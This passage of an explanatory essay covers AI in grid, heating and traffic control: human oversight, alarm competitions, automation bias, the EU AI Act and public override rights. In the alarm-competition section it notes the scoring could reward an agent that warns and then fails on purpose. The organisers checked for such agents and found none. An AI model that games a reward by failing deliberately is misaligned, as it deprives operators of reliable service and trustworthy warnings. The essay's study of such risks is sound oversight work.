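Economists who defend the measure reply that it respects people's own priorities. If a more reliable supply adds £15 a year to every household's bill, a poor household that values it at £5 ends up £10 a year worse off by its own judgement. They argue that governments should help poor households through taxes and benefits, which let people spend the money on what they need most.

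That reply is convincing when the people who benefit also pay. It is less so for load shedding, because a utility does not normally charge a household for being spared a blackout. If the family with the baby loses power, a promise that the tax system could compensate them will not keep their heating on.

One compromise is to ask people how much compensation they would want for losing power, since their income does not cap the answer. In a 2013 study for Ofgem and the British government, London Economics used this approach to value lost load at £16,940 per megawatt-hour for homes and small businesses at winter peaks. People who are used to having little may still ask for less.

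Another option is to weight the answers by income. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending suggests a weight of (median income ÷ household income)^1.3. If the family with the baby has half the median income, its £5 counts as about £12.30. If the other household has twice the median income, its £20 counts as about £8.10, so the family with the baby comes first. The exponent reflects a judgement about how much more a pound matters to a poorer household. With an exponent of 0.9, the richer household would still come first.

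## Human oversight in the control room

No matter who chooses the weights, the resulting plan usually goes to a control-room engineer, who has the last chance to stop it. Whether the engineer can stop it depends on how much time there is and what the screen shows.

### Four ways to share the work

Software can take part in a decision in four ways. It can inform the engineer, for example by warning that a line will be overloaded at six o'clock. It can recommend one or more actions. It can announce an action and carry it out unless the engineer vetoes it in time. Or it can act alone and report afterwards.

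In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) use three broader categories. Under "full human control", software may gather information and propose options, but people carry out every action. In joint decision-making, people and software can both decide and act, so each has to keep track of what the other is doing. Under full AI control, software runs simple functions by itself while a person directs them. They argue that no single division of work suits every situation.

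The difference between approval and veto matters most when nobody responds. If the engineer is on the phone, a recommendation lapses but an announced action goes ahead. Silence is weak evidence of consent in a busy control room, as it was among thermostat owners. Vetoes are therefore safest for actions that are easy to reverse, such as returning a substation to its usual layout.

### How long a person has

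The time left for a decision is the time until a limit is exceeded, minus the time needed to give the instruction and the time the remedy takes to work. TenneT's operators order switching by telephone. If phone calls took three of the engineer's five minutes in the earlier redispatch example, two would remain for the decision. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) notes that starting up generation can take a few hours, so an engineer may have to approve a remedy for the evening peak by lunchtime.

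| Time available | Typical task | Role of the software | What people can oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnecting a faulty line | Acts alone | Thresholds and tests |
| Seconds | Adjusting generators to steady the frequency | Acts alone | Targets, permitted range and alarms |
| Minutes | Relieving a line after a failure | Recommends, or acts unless vetoed | Each action, if time allows |
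| Hours | Planning switching and redispatch for later in the day | Recommends several plans | Each plan and the priorities behind it |
| A day | Preparing for different weather forecasts | Explores possible plans | Goals and the choice of forecasts |

In the first two rows, nobody can approve each action. A relay can disconnect a line before an engineer has read the alarm. Even simple decisions may be too numerous to check. A controller that adjusts generators every four seconds makes 900 decisions an hour, and an engineer who checked one a minute would see fewer than 7% of them.

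People then have to oversee the controller through its settings. They can choose its objective, its limits, the conditions in which it may operate, and what makes it hand over to a safe fallback, a tested, simpler mode of operation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want even fully automatic systems to be able to return to lower levels of automation after a fault, so that people can intervene in detail. Laws on human oversight, which the next section covers, have to allow for these differences in speed.

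In the Iberian blackout, the voltage rose too quickly for engineers to connect the remaining shunt reactors by hand, but officials could have changed the fixed power factor rule months earlier.

Where there is time for a person to take part, the best kind of involvement changes with the deadline. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. As real time approaches, forecasts become more certain but the pressure to decide grows. The researchers therefore designed three patterns of work for a future interface:

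- **Real time:** After an unexpected outage, the operator tells the software which region to search and gives it less than five minutes. The operator then picks one plan that would also withstand a further failure.
- **Later the same day:** The operator fixes the layout of one substation, asks for the best change at a second, and builds up a series of plans to adopt as conditions develop.
- **Day ahead:** The operator asks for plans under two different weather forecasts, then has the software test each plan against the other forecast.

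In all three, the operator narrows the search before seeing the answer, so oversight reaches the question as well as the result.

### Alerts before failure

Constant supervision is tiring, so another approach is to let an agent run the grid and send the operator an alarm when it expects to fail. RTE built its 2021 competition around this idea. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers limited alarms with a budget that represented the operator's attention. An agent could hold at most three units. Each alarm used one, and the agent regained 1.5 a day, so after three alarms in a row it had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

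Each alarm had to name which of three regions was in danger, and it was valid only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. A later alarm would leave the engineer no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal. In each scenario, the agent scored:

- 100 points if there was no blackout
- −200 points if there was a blackout without a valid alarm
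- up to 100 points for a valid alarm, depending on its timing, with a third taken off if it did not identify the right region.

In the paper's formula, the score falls in proportion to the distance between the warning time, *m*, and 35 minutes. The published results instead fit a squared version, 100 × (1 − ((*m* − 35)/25)²), with *m* in minutes. Under that version, a 20-minute warning earns 64 points with the right region and about 43 without it.

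An agent that sent a perfect alarm before a blackout earned the same 100 points on the alarm score as one that avoided the blackout. Only the operating-cost score, which made up the other 70% of the total, rewarded agents for avoiding blackouts. Marot and colleagues looked for agents that failed on purpose after sending an alarm and found none.

About 100 people took part. The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 week-long test scenarios. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of eight. Judging by their scores, only one of these nine alarms got full credit for identifying the region, so an engineer who responded would usually have had to search for the problem. Before each of the winner's other three blackouts, its last alarm came 10 minutes ahead, which was too late to count. Some of the good timing was luck, because an agent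 that had used up its alarm budget could not spoil a well-timed alarm by sending another.

The researchers then tested simple alarm rules on two more agents, using 24 month-long scenarios. The first agent never acted. A rule that raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios, and adding simulations of further line failures raised this to 21. The second agent took corrective action, and adding the same simulations raised its valid warnings only from 10 to 13. The rule wasted alarms on overloads that this agent could fix, and the failures it couldn't prevent were harder to predict. Better controllers may therefore raise fewer alarms, but the alarms they do raise may be less useful.

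In RTE's 2023 competition, agents had to predict whether they could cope with the loss of particular lines. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default rewards for each simulated attack on a line:

| | Blackout within an hour | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

If *p* is the probability of a blackout, an alert is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, and silence is worth 1 − 11*p*. The agent should therefore send an alert whenever *p* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. At that threshold, up to six in seven alerts could be false alarms, so someone has to judge whether engineers would still take the alerts seriously.

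The official 2023 score used its own version of this formula. In the scoring code, RTE (2023) gave operation a weight of 60%, alerts 25% and the use of renewable energy 15%. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, reports the results:

| Team | Operation | Renewables | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 65.0 |
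| Second place | 61.9 | 98.1 | 49.0 | 64.1 |
| Third place | 59.4 | 90.1 | 46.6 | 60.8 |

The winner won because of its score on alerts, since the runner-up did better on both other measures. But neither competition involved real operators. The organisers measured whether an agent could predict its own failure, but not whether an engineer with 35 minutes' notice could prevent the blackout.

### The GridOptions user study

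TenneT tested its GridOptions tool, which offers operators a shortlist of switching plans, with all eight senior operators in its user group (Viebahn et al., 2025). In individual sessions in the control room, each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust and worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the overloaded lines and opening a substation drawing.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
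|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. Only three operators rated workload and usability, and the researchers had chosen two of them because they had done especially well on the tasks. The low workload score is therefore poor evidence of how the weaker users would cope, or how anyone would cope during a storm.

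Operators could use the interface, but Viebahn and colleagues never included a bad plan, so the results don't show whether operators would catch one. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest testing it in further work. They also found that operators sometimes skipped the drawing that shows the exact switching, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time when the plan is right, but operators might miss an error that the drawing would show.

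A better test would plant flaws in some of the shortlists, such as an outdated forecast or a plan that leaves a hospital poorly connected. With only eight operators, each would need to review several flawed shortlists. If each reviewed one and all eight caught the flaw, the long-run detection rate could still plausibly be only about 70%.

### What AI4REALNET has measured

The GridOptions study received funding from AI4REALNET, the European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios. It also mentions protocols for measuring trust, workload and user experience, but gives no measurements from operators in any of the three sectors. According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, the results are to come from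 two validation campaigns.

*AINETUS*, Bessa's February 2026 presentation of the project's software, includes a program that predicts when an AI agent will fail, but it too reports no results from operators. The project runs until March 2027, and its published evidence so far on how operators work with AI is much stronger on methods than on outcomes. The GridOptions scores cover only power grids.

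Other projects partly fill the gap for air traffic. CODA predicts controllers' mental state to decide when automation should take over tasks. It reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue in an exercise with controllers, but the technology is still at an early stage. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) had expert instructors assess AI agents on a simulator course that regulators have certified for trainee controllers. This is a useful way to test an agent against human standards before anyone relies on it, but it doesn't test whether a controller would notice the agent's mistakes.

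On German railways, dispatchers already accept or reject AI recommendations in live operation. They then phone the signaller, who sets the route. Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers* reports that the network operator plans to replace the calls with a digital process by the end of 2027. A record of which recommendations dispatchers rejected, and what happened next, would be valuable evidence. In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta conclude that researchers still lack consistent ways to validate decision support systems with users.

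### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

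The participants were not engineers responsible for a grid, so the size of the effect may differ among operators, but the same mechanism plausibly applies. An operator can accept a plan at once, but rejecting it may mean an hour of manual simulation. Germany's digital process could likewise make accepting a recommendation easier than questioning it. The result on sceptics also suggests that designers should not simply try to raise trust. TenneT's operators, with a trust score of 69 and a neutral attitude to relying on AI, may be better overseers than a more enthusiastic group.

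In a survey of studies on AI explanations, expertise and realistic tasks weakened the effect, but expertise does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

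On 14 August 2003, a blackout in North America cut off power to about 50 million people. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stopped working shortly after two that afternoon, and the operators did not know for more than an hour. Three major lines failed during that time. Neighbouring grid operators phoned about problems, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no alarms and did not recognise the danger. The software was not AI and had recommended nothing, but the operators took the absence of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy. Operators face the same risk with any agent that is supposed to call them when it needs help.

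One accident cannot show how often this happens, but together with the radiology result it is enough to reject the assumption that trained professionals will reliably catch a machine's mistakes.

### Losing the skill to take over

A safe fallback often depends on people who can still do the job by hand. Marot, Rozier and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could erode operators' knowledge of their part of the grid, which could be catastrophic when the system fails. They recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. AI4REALNET researchers make a similar argument in *A methodical approach to AI-supported human learning in complex task environments*, comparing an opaque recommendation to a teacher who simply gives the answer to a maths problem.

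These arguments don't rest on measurements of grid operators, and the best measurements come from other professions. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the fall.

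Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If grid operators are similar, they would still know how to order a switch but would get worse at working out which one, which is the part of the job that a planning tool takes over.

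### Evidence for several options

One response to both problems is for software to present evidence for and against several options, rather than give a single answer, and leave the judgement to a person. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. GridOptions uses a form of it.

Suppose the software recommends reconfiguring one substation. The engineer can accept or reject the plan, but has little basis for deciding beyond confidence in the software. An evaluative display might instead show that this plan cuts the worst line load from 104% to 93% but requires operating six switches, while another plan cuts it to 97% with two. The engineer then has to compare the plans, and may know that one of the six switches has been sticking.

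Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that offering a shortlist instead of a single recommendation reduces both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI. This is plausible, but the GridOptions study cannot confirm it because it did not compare the two. Comparing options also takes time, and an engineer with two minutes to act may need one good plan.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest further changes to GridOptions. Operators could enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's, which would also keep their planning skills in use. The tool could alert them when it recommends an action they have not seen before, or prompt them to check whether a plan fits what they know. It could also show how uncertain its results are, which the current version does not.

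### When the display repeats the objective

The main table in GridOptions shows the same line loads and switching that the tool minimises, which helps an engineer spot a plan that is too complicated or leaves a line overloaded. But if the designers left something out of the objective, the table leaves it out too. Every plan on the shortlist can then look good, and choosing between them does not correct the omission.

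Engineers can sometimes fill the gap from experience, for example by distrusting a layout they have never used. They are less likely to know how customers fare. Van der Sar and colleagues explain that a transmission operator sees consumption only as combined load, and its responsibility generally ends at the transformer that lowers the voltage for local networks. Customers' homes are beyond that point, so even the most attentive engineer has no reading that would show that a flat is cold.

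The display needs at least one measure that the optimiser does not use, preferably from a separate source. For a tool that minimises line loads, this could be voltage. If designers later add that measure to the objective, they need a new one for checking, because the software will then be optimising the old one. Operators should also agree in advance what reading would make them stop the system. Otherwise, they may be tempted to dismiss a bad reading on the independent measure when the main score is good.

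## Oversight by regulators and by the people affected

Control-room engineers can reject an AI system's plan but rarely choose the objective behind it, and the residents of a cold flat may not know that the system has an objective. Regulators could examine objectives on their behalf, but most of their rules so far deal with safety and security.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. One high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories in May 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, lists three conditions that an infrastructure system must meet:

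- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- That use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
- The organisation using it has the legal status of a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a danger or limiting damage. Tools that only improve performance, efficiency or cost do not count. The heating software in the block of flats would not qualify, no matter how cold the top floor became, because it minimises a bill and the landlord is not a critical entity.

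Most forecasting tools also fall outside the high-risk category. In its draft examples, the European Commission treats a program that forecasts energy demand as not high-risk if other systems handle the core safety functions. It reaches the same conclusion about a program that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision. The Commission accepts that errors in such a forecast could mislead the market, disturb the grid and interrupt supply, but it sees no direct link between the program and these harms.

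Software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but a platform that only analyses traffic flow is not. An agent like the one that made simulated pedestrians wait 14 minutes could therefore come under the Act if a critical entity used it at a real junction in the EU.

The boundary is less clear for power grids. The draft classifies a program as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as distributing load or shutting equipment down, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check. One control-room tool could fit both descriptions. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, so putting a person in charge of the final decision does not by itself determine whether the tool is high-risk.

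None of the Commission's examples mentions load shedding or rationing. A program that cuts demand to stop the grid from collapsing would probably qualify, since it limits physical damage. A program that only chooses which districts lose power, after another system has calculated the amount, looks more like an excluded optimisation tool, even though it decides who goes without heat. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidance is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

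Providers can also claim an exemption for systems that do minor tasks, such as collecting background material before a person makes an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies, but must document their reasons and register the system. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules. A tool that recommends a specific decision does more than preparatory work, so a program that recommends switching plans could not be exempted on that ground. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a grid does more than a minor task.

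### What the Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and bring the system to a safe stop. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, context of use and degree of autonomy. The Act therefore does not require an engineer to approve every action of a controller that adjusts generators every few seconds.

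The article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a reviewer could reasonably ask about a cold home. But the article gives the power to intervene to people the operator appoints, not to the household.

Beyond Article 14, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation that explains what the system optimises and how much its different parameters matter. Authorities can ask for this documentation, but the public has no general right to see it. Some other high-risk systems must be assessed for their effects on fundamental rights, and people affected by their decisions have a right to an explanation. The Act exempts critical infrastructure from both requirements. Anyone who suspects a breach can still complain to the national authority.

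These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private operator that installs a controller in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting these duties. If changing the controller's objective counts as a significant design change, the operator would also have a reason to keep a poor objective, because replacing it would end the exemption.

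### Rules in New York, Britain and elsewhere

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report how they use AI. The order, quoted in Utility Dive, requires "a complete inventory" of uses, along with each utility's policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with accepted frameworks for governing AI. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), the reports are due twice a year, the first within 60 days, and must state what kind of model each system uses.

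The commission is worried about invented outputs, bias, privacy, configuration errors, cyberattacks and brittle systems. It admits the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear", so an inventory is a sensible start. But neither account of the order mentions a duty to report what each system optimises. A utility could list "machine learning for planning repairs" without revealing whether the program minimises cost, total customer minutes or the longest wait. Since the order defines AI systems partly by the objectives that people give them, the commission could add a question about those objectives to the form.

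Other states are also asking utilities about AI, though not always out of concern. Priest reports in *Power play* that an Arizona commissioner asked the largest utilities about their current and planned uses of AI to explore how it could improve reliability and customer service.

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It asks companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Of the rules compared here, it comes closest to asking companies to question the objective on customers' behalf, because they cannot judge whether a heating programme is fair without considering what it optimises and who is left uncomfortable. However, the guidance describes good practice and creates no new legal duties.

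The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the grid. Its emergency standard requires operators to plan how they would shed load quickly enough, and to try to spare circuits that the grid itself depends on, such as those supplying critical natural gas facilities. The standard affects who loses power, but its purpose is to keep the grid reliable, and it does not address whether the same households lose power every time.

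As introduced, Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) would have required a way to shut down AI that controls critical infrastructure. The enacted version instead requires a risk management policy based on recognised frameworks. A shutdown plan would have helped if the AI malfunctioned, but it would not have revealed that a working system had a bad objective.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a resident complains that a flat was at 14°C on 12 January. A reviewer needs three kinds of record to find out why.

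The first is a log of the system's inputs and actions, including the forecast, the price of power, the commands to the pumps and any human override. The reviewer can use it to simulate the evening again with a perfect forecast. If the flat stays warm, the forecast was at fault. If it still gets cold, but stays warm once the reviewer adds an 18°C minimum, the problem lies in the objective. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a resident who complains in September about a cold evening in January.

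The second is a record of outcomes by group. If 180 flats are at 19.6°C and 20 top-floor flats are at 14°C, the average is still about 19°C. Grouping flats by floor is easy, but grouping them by residents' health or income raises privacy problems, so a utility might use an existing register of customers with medical needs.

Third, the reviewer needs a dated history of changes to the objective. If the top floor became colder in the second week of January, for example, the reviewer needs to know whether someone changed a weight in the objective the week before.

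### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a standard document for this history. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a trained model and its performance but include little about why the designers chose an objective or what happens as the system changes its surroundings. For example, two navigation apps with identical traffic models will suggest different routes if one minimises travel time and the other minimises fuel. Drivers following a routing app can also congest a suburban shortcut, which changes the traffic the app predicts.

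In a Reward Report, designers state what the system optimises, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. They update the report whenever the system or their assumptions change. For the block of flats, the central part might look like this:

| Date | Objective | Reason | Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Lowest bill | First version | Flats stay warm for three hours without heat | Any flat below 18°C |
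| 20 January | Lowest bill, with every hallway at 18°C or above | Top floor fell to 14°C | Hallways are as warm as bedrooms | Complaints from flats with warm hallways |
| 3 March | Same, with a charge for high peak load | New electricity tariff | Every flat shares the reductions | The same flats turned down every evening |

If the first row had been on file, the landlord would have had a test to run before the first cold evening. A reviewer could see from the third row that the landlord had added an aim that might affect some flats more than others.

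Gilbert and colleagues intend the reports to help outside reviewers as well as designers. They drafted sample reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and Project Flow, which applies reinforcement learning to traffic. The samples show that people can write such reports, but they don't show that the reports prevent harm. A company could fill a report with vague entries such as "improve efficiency". A learned system may also fail to achieve even its stated objective, as the agent that ignored pedestrians probably did, so a reviewer has to read the history alongside the outcomes.

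### A right to override

Records help people find a problem, but they don't give anyone the power to stop it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human control usually focuses on the professional who uses an AI system instead of the person affected by it. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes giving some of this control to public bodies. The proposal covers municipal and contracted systems for demand response, building management and traffic signals. It has three levels:

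| Who can act | Grounds | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|
| Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| Designated municipal controller | A measure of equity, accessibility or service quality passes its threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board with community members | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

Any resident may ask for an override, but only the controller or the board can order the two longer holds. Every override leads to a public notice, a log and a report. A 30-day hold also requires a plan to fix the problem.

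The main measure of equity is the disparity ratio:

*D* = (harm to the group ÷ the group's baseline) / (harm to everyone else ÷ everyone else's baseline)

In a power shortage, harm is unserved energy and the baseline is demand. If a group loses 12% of its supply and everyone else loses 10%, *D* is 1.2, which Mushkani suggests as the trigger. Mushkani also suggests a trigger of 30 minutes of lost accessibility for a group within 24 hours. Mushkani offers these numbers as illustrations and wants each community to set its own.

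When a measure passes its threshold, the system changes to its safe fallback:

- **Power:** Cuts rotate between areas, clinics and lifts keep their supply, and a fixed N-1 procedure without machine learning runs the dispatch.
- **Buildings:** Occupied rooms stay between 20 and 24°C, with a limit on carbon dioxide.
- **Traffic:** Signals follow a fixed timetable with a walk phase in every cycle and at most 60 seconds of red for pedestrians. Buses get priority on chosen routes.

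Mushkani combines this right with a deliberative audit method. Before launch, operators and community organisations agree on which services to protect, work through scenarios using past data, and rehearse an emergency. The software also runs in shadow mode, making decisions without carrying them out. The municipality then decides whether to launch it. After an incident, reviewers look for causes without assigning blame and publish their findings. Municipal staff and community groups helped choose the measures and fallbacks, but did not endorse any particular threshold.

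Mushkani also offers a proof that the power fallback keeps inequality within bounds, claiming that if *D* stays at or below the limit at every step, it will do so over the whole period. This is not true in general. Suppose a protected group needs 90 MWh in the daytime and 10 MWh in the evening, and everyone else needs the reverse. If the fallback cuts both groups by 50% in the daytime and by 10% in the evening, *D* is 1 each time. Over the day, however, the protected group loses 46 of its 100 MWh and everyone else loses 14, so *D* is 3.3. The result holds if both groups' demand rises and falls together. Otherwise, the fallback has to keep a running total of each group's losses.

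### Three simulations

Mushkani tested the idea on synthetic data in three settings.

| Measure | Original controller | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Unserved energy, protected group | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Unserved energy, general customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Total unserved energy | 76.51 MWh | 76.51 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Seniors' hours of discomfort | 2 | 0 |
| Building's energy use | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
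| Average vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Average deviation from planned gap between buses | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The first simulation covers a day of power shortage, and the protected group is customers with medical or accessibility needs. Disparity fell from 5.61 to 0.69, but the size of that fall depends on the weights Mushkani gave the original controller, which disadvantaged this group. Harsher weights would have produced a larger fall. Mushkani also held the total cut constant, so the simulation cannot show whether sharing it more fairly would reduce total service, as it did in Sundar and colleagues' tests on a network with broken lines.

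The override also harms general customers, who lose more than twice as much energy as before. Their disparity ratio relative to the protected group is 1/0.69, or 1.45, which would trigger an override if the 1.2 limit applied to both groups. The figures imply that general customers use about three times as much power as the protected group, so equal percentage cuts would have taken about 19 MWh from the protected group instead of 14. A civic board has good reasons to cut a smaller percentage from people who rely on medical equipment, but it should defend this as a decision to give them priority.

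In the second simulation, older people use a community centre until ten at night, but the heating schedule lowers the temperature at eight. When staff report that the building is occupied, the heating stays on, which increases energy use by 1.1%. This is the most convincing of the three cases because the staff have information that the software lacks and the fallback is simple. A correct calendar would have worked just as well, but only for events that someone had entered.

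The third simulation models 16 junctions. The override starts when the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds or when buses become too irregular. It cuts pedestrians' average wait by 48.2 seconds and delays the average vehicle by 6 seconds. If each vehicle carries one person, the override saves time overall when there is at least one pedestrian for every eight vehicles.

However, the pedestrian figures are hard to reconcile with the fallback. If a red light lasts at most 60 seconds and people arrive at random, the average wait at one crossing should be less than 30 seconds, but the reported average is 54.6 seconds. The override may have been active for only part of the run, or each figure may cover more than one crossing. As Mushkani acknowledges, the simulations estimate relative effects and do not forecast outcomes in any particular city.

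### Delay, false alarms and misuse

A public body needs time to collect evidence and decide on an override. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout was too fast for a municipal controller to respond. The Texas blackouts lasted for days, long enough for a 72-hour order to matter. But a fallback that relied on rotating the power cuts might have failed there, because many utilities were unable to rotate them.

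Chance can also raise the disparity ratio. Suppose a fault cuts off one of 20 protected customers and 20 of 2,000 others. The loss rates are 5% and 1%, so *D* is 5 because of a single customer. A sensible trigger would therefore require a minimum amount of harm, or a disparity that lasts several days. If nobody outside the group loses power, the formula divides by zero, so the rules need a separate test for that case.

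Mushkani warns that people may use overrides strategically. Drivers who dislike bus priority might campaign to have it suspended, and a neighbourhood whose residents have time and lawyers could file more requests than a poorer one. Annual statistics on who asked for overrides and who benefited would make such patterns easier to spot. An attacker who could falsify the measurements might also force a grid into its fallback without touching the controller.

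The fallback itself can be dangerous. If software has rearranged a grid to relieve a line, returning to the usual layout during the evening peak could overload that line again. A fallback that engineers tested three years ago may not suit today's solar output. Engineers would have to keep testing the fallback and practise using it, and that work would need funding.

### The case for leaving the power with operators

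There are strong reasons to leave real-time control of a transmission grid with its operators. They can see the whole network, can act within minutes and are responsible if the power fails. One city's decision to pause a controller could push power onto a neighbouring city's lines. Mushkani's proposal largely leaves real-time control with grid operators, since it covers municipal services.

The argument is weaker for decisions about the objective. Companies choose many objectives themselves, and their performance is often measured by the same figures that their software optimises. When Xcel locked thermostats in Colorado, it also decided when to unlock them. Engineers' technical knowledge also does not settle how much discomfort a utility may impose to save a megawatt.

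A public body and engineers could divide the work by how quickly a decision has to be made. The public body could set minimum standards months ahead and order a return to the fallback by a certain deadline. Engineers would then choose a safe moment to switch, or refuse and publish their reasons. Traffic lights and community buildings could have shorter deadlines than power grids, because their fallbacks are simpler and a mistake affects fewer people.

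Some problems should not need an override. A council can build a maximum wait for pedestrians into the controller from the start. If a civic board has to order the same 30-day hold every winter, the municipality should change the objective.
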